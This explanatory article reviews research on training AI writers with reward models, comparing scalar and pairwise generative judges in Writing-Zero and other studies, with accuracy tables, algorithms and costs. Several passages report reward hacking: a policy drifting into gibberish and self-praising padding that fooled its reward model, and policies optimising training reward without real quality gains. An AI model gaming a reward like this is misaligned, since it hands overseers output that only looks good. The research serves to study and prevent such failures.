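WriteEval's requests are in Chinese and cover many kinds of writing, including contracts, business emails and project plans. Only 51 of the 890 are for fiction or stories, so the results apply more to practical writing. RLMR also kept responses from growing as long as they did under the writing reward alone, probably because many requests limit the length. But RLMR's checker enforces only what the request states, so it wouldn't penalize a story for using the word "galactic" unless the request ruled that word out, which few readers would think to do.

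## Does a more accurate reward model train a better writer?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, because measuring that takes far less time than training a policy. This works only if the more accurate reward model also trains the better writer. Three studies of creative writing measured both reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained writer, and in two of them the less accurate reward model usually trained the better writer.

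### Writing-Zero

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, June 2025) compares two reward models for writing tasks, mostly in Chinese. The first is a scalar model trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. The second is a generative model with 32 billion parameters that reads two texts together. It lists what matters for the request, critiques both texts on those points, then scores each from 0 to 10.

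The researchers used the scalar model to choose the generative model's training data. They kept about 10,000 writing pairs in which the chosen text scored high and well above the rejected one. The generative model first learned to imitate critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only those that reached the right verdict whichever text came first. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for scoring the chosen text higher. The researchers had to stop this stage early because their method skips pairs that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and it was eventually skipping more than 95% of all pairs.

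On held-out preferences, the scalar model was clearly more accurate:

| Reward model | Cultural and creative writing | Everyday writing |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| Generative, one verdict | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| Generative, majority of eight verdicts | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Skywork (27B), general-purpose scalar model | 56.4% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untrained judge | 53.0% | 46.8% |

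### How BRPO turns verdicts into updates

GRPO needs comparable scores for all the texts in a group, but a pairwise judge's scores only describe the two texts it has just read. Jia and colleagues therefore designed Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO):

1. The policy writes a group of texts for one prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares the other texts with the reference.
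4. A text that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and a text that doesn't gets −1.
5. The algorithm drops the group if the verdicts are too lopsided. In a group of 16, wins and losses may differ by at most 9.

The last step handles groups in which the reference happens to be the worst text. Without it, the update would make every other text in the group more probable, however mediocre, because they all beat the reference.

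BRPO doesn't subtract a group average, because wins and losses should balance over many groups when the reference is random. The balance isn't exact, because a tie counts as a loss. If the judge votes twice, a text must win both votes to count as a win. When two texts are equally good and each vote is a coin flip, a text wins both only a quarter of the time, so the average advantage is −0.5.

A narrow win gives a story the same advantage as a clear one. But over many groups, a story that beats 80% of the policy's other stories has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so better stories gain more. As the policy improves, each story is also compared with better ones. The researchers had considered using a good text from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy would soon have surpassed it.

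### Which writer was better

Jia and colleagues trained writers from both a base model that had only learned to predict text and a version fine-tuned on examples. They paired the scalar model with GRPO and the generative model with BRPO. The in-house test has 211 requests. Liao and colleagues also used the public benchmark, WritingBench, for RLMR.

| Starting model | Reward | In-house test | WritingBench |
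|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base | scalar | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base | generative | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned | none | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned | scalar | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned | generative | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The less accurate reward model produced the better writer on the in-house test from both starting points. The writer trained with the scalar model scored higher on WritingBench both times. There is good reason to distrust the WritingBench result for the base model. Early in the scalar run, the researchers noticed that some responses had turned into gibberish, yet this writer got the highest WritingBench score of all six. Its responses also had an average length of 1,872, of which 417 was explanation of how well the response met the request. For the writer trained with the generative model, the average was 1,292, with 58 of explanation. But nobody reported gibberish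 from the fine-tuned model, so its WritingBench result is harder to dismiss.

People compared the two fine-tuned writers on 166 requests. The writer trained with the generative model won 28 times and lost 18 times, with 120 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 46 comparisons that weren't ties would occur almost one time in five. The writer trained with the generative model had a much clearer advantage over the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning, with 47 wins, 13 losses and 106 ties.

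The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the algorithm and the training data changed with it. The scalar model was trained on 200,000 pairs on all subjects, and the generative one on a small, clean set about writing. BRPO is unlikely to explain the shorter responses by itself. If a judge overrates length, longer responses will usually beat the reference, and BRPO will reward them just as GRPO would. The judge or its data more likely made the responses shorter, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

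A scalar reward model also scored the in-house test. The researchers trained it on human judgments of earlier responses to the same 211 requests and found that it agreed well with people. It gave the gibberish low scores, although no policy had trained against it and learned its weaknesses. This suggests that a scalar model with closely matched training data can recognise at least this kind of failure. The result is therefore evidence that the reward model used to train the policy was easy to exploit, but poor evidence that scalar models in general can't judge writing.

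### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found a similar reversal between two kinds of generative judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026). An answer-only judge reads two stories and outputs A or B, while a reasoning judge writes out its thinking before answering.

The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge on 21,000 pairs from LitBench, a dataset of Reddit votes on stories. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They treated this "gold" judge as the standard for everything that followed. They used it to relabel almost 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

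Each small judge then trained policies through online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories, the judge picks the better story in each pair, and the DPO loss updates the policy. The small judge judged each pair in both orders, and the software dropped pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. The gold judge compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

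On fixed pairs, reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size. As rewards, they usually did worse:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
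| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which means the gold judge would prefer the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time. Answer-only policies also lost fewer points between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130 for the others.

More training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge was right on 79.2% of a fixed set of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. A developer who keeps only the most accurate checkpoint could therefore discard one that trains a better policy.

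Large differences in accuracy still mattered. With the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, a policy's rating peaked at 961 if the judge had been trained on preferences and 476 if it had not. With reasoning judges, the peaks were 803 and 542. But by step 460, the policy with the trained reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the policy with the untrained one. Larger judges also usually produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

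### Why the number of errors is not enough

Preference accuracy measures how often a judge picks the better story in a pair, but the effect on a policy also depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second makes most of its mistakes when one story ends with a sentimental epilogue, which it always prefers. The first judge's errors push the policy in many directions and largely cancel out. Most of the second judge's errors push the policy towards epilogues, and as the policy writes more of them, more of the stories being scored contain the feature that misleads the judge.

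Raychev and colleagues make a related point with the DPO loss, where reversing a label changes the update by an amount that depends on the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train a policy very differently. The judges also disagree about which pairs to drop. Accuracy on a fixed set of human stories is also weak evidence of accuracy on the stories the policy is writing by step 400. The researchers did not measure how much each factor contributed, so they offer them only as possible explanations.

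### Limits of the reversal

The gold judge that sets the standard in these experiments is itself a model, trained on votes on human-written stories, and nobody checked whether it agreed with readers about the policies' stories. It is also an answer-only judge from the same model family as the smaller judges, so some of the answer-only lead may come from shared quirks. This applies especially to unfamiliar text, where fine-tuned judges might revert to the preferences of the models they were fine-tuned from.

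Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, one from an answer-only policy and one from a reasoning policy. It chose the answer-only story 42 times, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. That interval is too wide to confirm or rule out a moderate advantage. The second judge came from the same model family as the first, and no people took part.

The judges differed in training method as well as in reasoning. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the correct letter, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. Each setting also had only one policy run per kind of judge, and the intervals in the table don't include variation between runs. The study gives reason for caution about choosing a reward model by its accuracy, but it doesn't show whether scalar or generative rewards are better, because no policy was trained with a Bradley-Terry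 scalar model.

The stories also became much less varied despite their high ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories that the answer-only policy wrote at its peak had the same opening line.

### A case where accuracy did pay

In the third study, *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), another group at Alibaba, trained reward models to predict which of two story continuations professional screenwriters would prefer. Each continuation had to follow a given outline, cast of characters and earlier plot. On 500 test pairs, their 32-billion-parameter generative model was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on the task.

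They then used the generative model to train a 72-billion-parameter writer, converting verdicts into rewards of 1 and −1 with a random reference, as in BRPO. In a second run, they kept the optimiser and its weighting of rewards but replaced the generative model with the Bradley-Terry one. Human judges preferred the writer trained with the generative model 62.7% of the time. Of the comparisons in the three studies, this one comes closest to changing only the reward model.

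The result shows that a reasonably accurate reward model beats one that is barely better than guessing. The weaker model's 54.1% accuracy on 500 test pairs is less than two standard errors above chance. The result doesn't show what would happen with a good scalar model, such as the one in *Writing-Zero* that was ahead by 7 points. The generative model also had help from first imitating about 1,400 written explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a scalar model can't do.

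Together, the three studies suggest that accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models but unreliable for choosing between decent ones. Li and colleagues' scalar model and the untrained judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* predicted preferences poorly, and both trained weaker writers, at least at their peak. When a less accurate model trained the better writer, all the models being compared had learned something about the preferences.

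### Comparisons and rubrics in other writing systems

Several other systems from 2026 reward writing through comparisons. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that first writes criteria for each request. These might be the twist and atmosphere for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. Each text then earns 2 points if it beats another text from its group and loses 2 if it doesn't.

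Their 8-billion-parameter judge reached 80.7% on LitBench, slightly above the best scalar model's 78%. The paper describes its figures as agreement with commercial AI judges, but the baselines match those judges' known accuracy on the Reddit votes, so the 80.7% is probably accuracy on votes too. The researchers argue that absolute scores are unstable because an 8 out of 10 means little without something to compare it with. That is a fair objection to asking a model for marks, but it applies less well to Bradley-Terry models, whose scores come from comparisons.

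*UniCreative* also includes length penalties of up to 5 points in its reward. Wei and colleagues added them because policies drifted towards making short pieces long-winded and long pieces too short, which the pairwise judge alone evidently didn't prevent. With all the rewards combined, an 8-billion-parameter writer's score on WritingBench rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, but the researchers didn't train a writer with scalar rewards for comparison.

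*R2-Write* (2026) uses a rubric to compare each text with a fixed, high-quality reference. The fixed reference gives the policy a stable target, but the comparisons become less informative once most of the policy's texts beat it. A second reward encourages the policy to notice and fix problems in its reasoning before it answers. The policy receives this reward only if the final text also gets a positive reward, which makes it harder to gain reward by only appearing to revise.

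*Rubric Curriculum RL* uses no human preferences. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of stories in a group of eight on a single criterion, such as whether the plot has a clear structure. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven it beats. Every 100 steps, the method adds another criterion, gives it half of the total weight, and splits the rest equally among the earlier ones.

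The researchers chose 100 steps based on runs that trained models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Even an accurate judge of one criterion is a poor training target on its own. An ordinary rubric, with all the criteria present from the start, had the same weakness. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not improve consistently.

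GPT-5.2 judged the stories from different versions of the method against the starting model's:

| Reward | All criteria at once | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| AI compares stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories rather than marking them. Three professional annotators, who each judged 500 pairs, also preferred the fully trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. Switching from marks to comparisons helped much less on medical questions, where the criteria are easier to check, which fits the idea that comparisons matter most when quality is subjective. But the marks came from a language model with a rubric, so the experiment did not test scores from a reward model trained on readers' comparisons.

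### Scalar models still in use

Scalar scores for fiction have recently been more successful for choosing stories than for training writers. *StoryAlign* describes two 8-billion-parameter models that score one story at a time, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Some pairs came from readership figures on a Chinese literary site, but in most, a language model had rewritten, continued or judged the stories. The better model picked the preferred story out of four 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. The other, which started from a different base model, reached 61.4%.

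The researchers then generated 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. When the new reward models and older ones each picked a story, people ranked the new models' pick lower less than 30% of the time. This best-of-n selection is an easier test than reinforcement learning, because the model writing the stories doesn't change in response to the scores. The researchers did not train a policy on the scores.

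Scalar models can also work in reinforcement learning when something else limits how much the policy can exploit them. RLMR used a constraint checker for this, and Baldo and colleagues used evolving penalties. In both, the scalar model remained the main measure of quality.

Baldo and colleagues defend keeping the scalar model because a rubric rewards only what its authors thought to write down. Even experts can struggle to apply a rubric, and they cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating AI responses with a shared, calibrated one. Spangher and colleagues' results also favour learning from preferences over writing a rubric. The penalties handle faults that are easy to name once somebody has seen them, such as a refrain that appears in every story.

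A pairwise judge can look for specific differences between two texts, and it can vote several times, whereas a scalar model gives the same answer every time. One weakness is that the order of the texts affects its choice. In *Writing-Zero*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first text about 60% of the time, and the generative model trained on its critiques initially favoured the second. *Writing-Zero* largely corrected this with balanced training data and reinforcement learning.

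### The cost of a judgment

Suppose a policy writes eight stories of 700 tokens for a prompt, and a written critique takes 500 tokens. Leaving out the prompt and instructions, judging the group once requires:

| Method | Judgments | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 5,600 | 0 |
| Answer-only judge, one reference | 7 | 9,800 | 7 |
| Judge that writes a critique, one reference | 7 | 9,800 | 3,500 |
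| Answer-only judge, every pair | 28 | 39,200 | 28 |
| Answer-only judge, every pair on 13 criteria | 364 | 509,600 | 364 |

A model writes tokens much more slowly than it reads them, because it can process a finished text all at once but has to generate new text one token at a time. Writing the eight stories takes 5,600 tokens, so critiques add almost two thirds to the amount of text generated. An answer-only judge avoids nearly all of this extra generation. If the choice were only between the two kinds of generative judge, the results of Raychev and colleagues would favour the answer-only judge.

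Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments a pairwise method needs, and so does a second vote. In *Writing-Zero*, two votes per comparison raised the writer's in-house score only from 3.84 to 3.86. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 texts takes 120 comparisons. *Rubric Curriculum RL* suggests a tournament that pairs texts with similar records, as in chess. For a group of G texts, the number of comparisons would then grow roughly as G log G instead of G².

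Evolving penalties take less compute than comparing every pair, but checking for the listed faults adds one judgment per story, which reduces the scalar model's compute advantage. The search for new faults runs alongside training without delaying it.

A more expensive judge can make a good writer cheaper to train if it lets useful training continue, as the gradual rubric did for more than 1,000 steps. If scalar scores make a run collapse after 100 steps, the developer has wasted the money spent on generating the stories as well as on judging them.

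### What a fair test would hold fixed

In a fair comparison, researchers would train a Bradley-Terry model, an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge from the same base model on the same human preference pairs, then use each to train a copy of the same policy on the same prompts. If the reasoning judge also learned from another model's critiques, training a second version without them would show how much they contributed.

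The algorithm has to stay the same too, and it can. A scalar model can work with BRPO, which only uses whether a text scored higher than the reference. A pairwise judge can work with GRPO if each text's reward is the share of its group that it beats. Running both kinds of reward model with both algorithms would give four writers. Jia and colleagues trained only two, scalar with GRPO and generative with BRPO, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered.

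The researchers would also need to measure accuracy on the policy's own stories. At several points in training, readers could compare pairs of its latest stories, and each reward model could predict their choices. If the reward model that best predicted these choices also trained the best writer, the reversals would come from testing accuracy on the wrong texts. If it didn't, the size and direction of its errors would be the more likely cause.

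Readers who did not contribute to the training data would make the final comparison. About 800 comparisons, not counting ties, are enough to detect a 55–45 preference 80% of the time. *Writing-Zero* had 46 between its two fine-tuned writers. Each method would need several runs, with the best checkpoint chosen on separate prompts. The readers should also see several stories by the same writer, because they can't tell from a single pair that a writer reuses the same opening line.

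Such a test could give every method the same number of training steps or the same amount of compute. Equal steps would show which reward improves the writer more per story. If compute were equal, whatever the scalar model saved could go toward more stories or a larger network, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.
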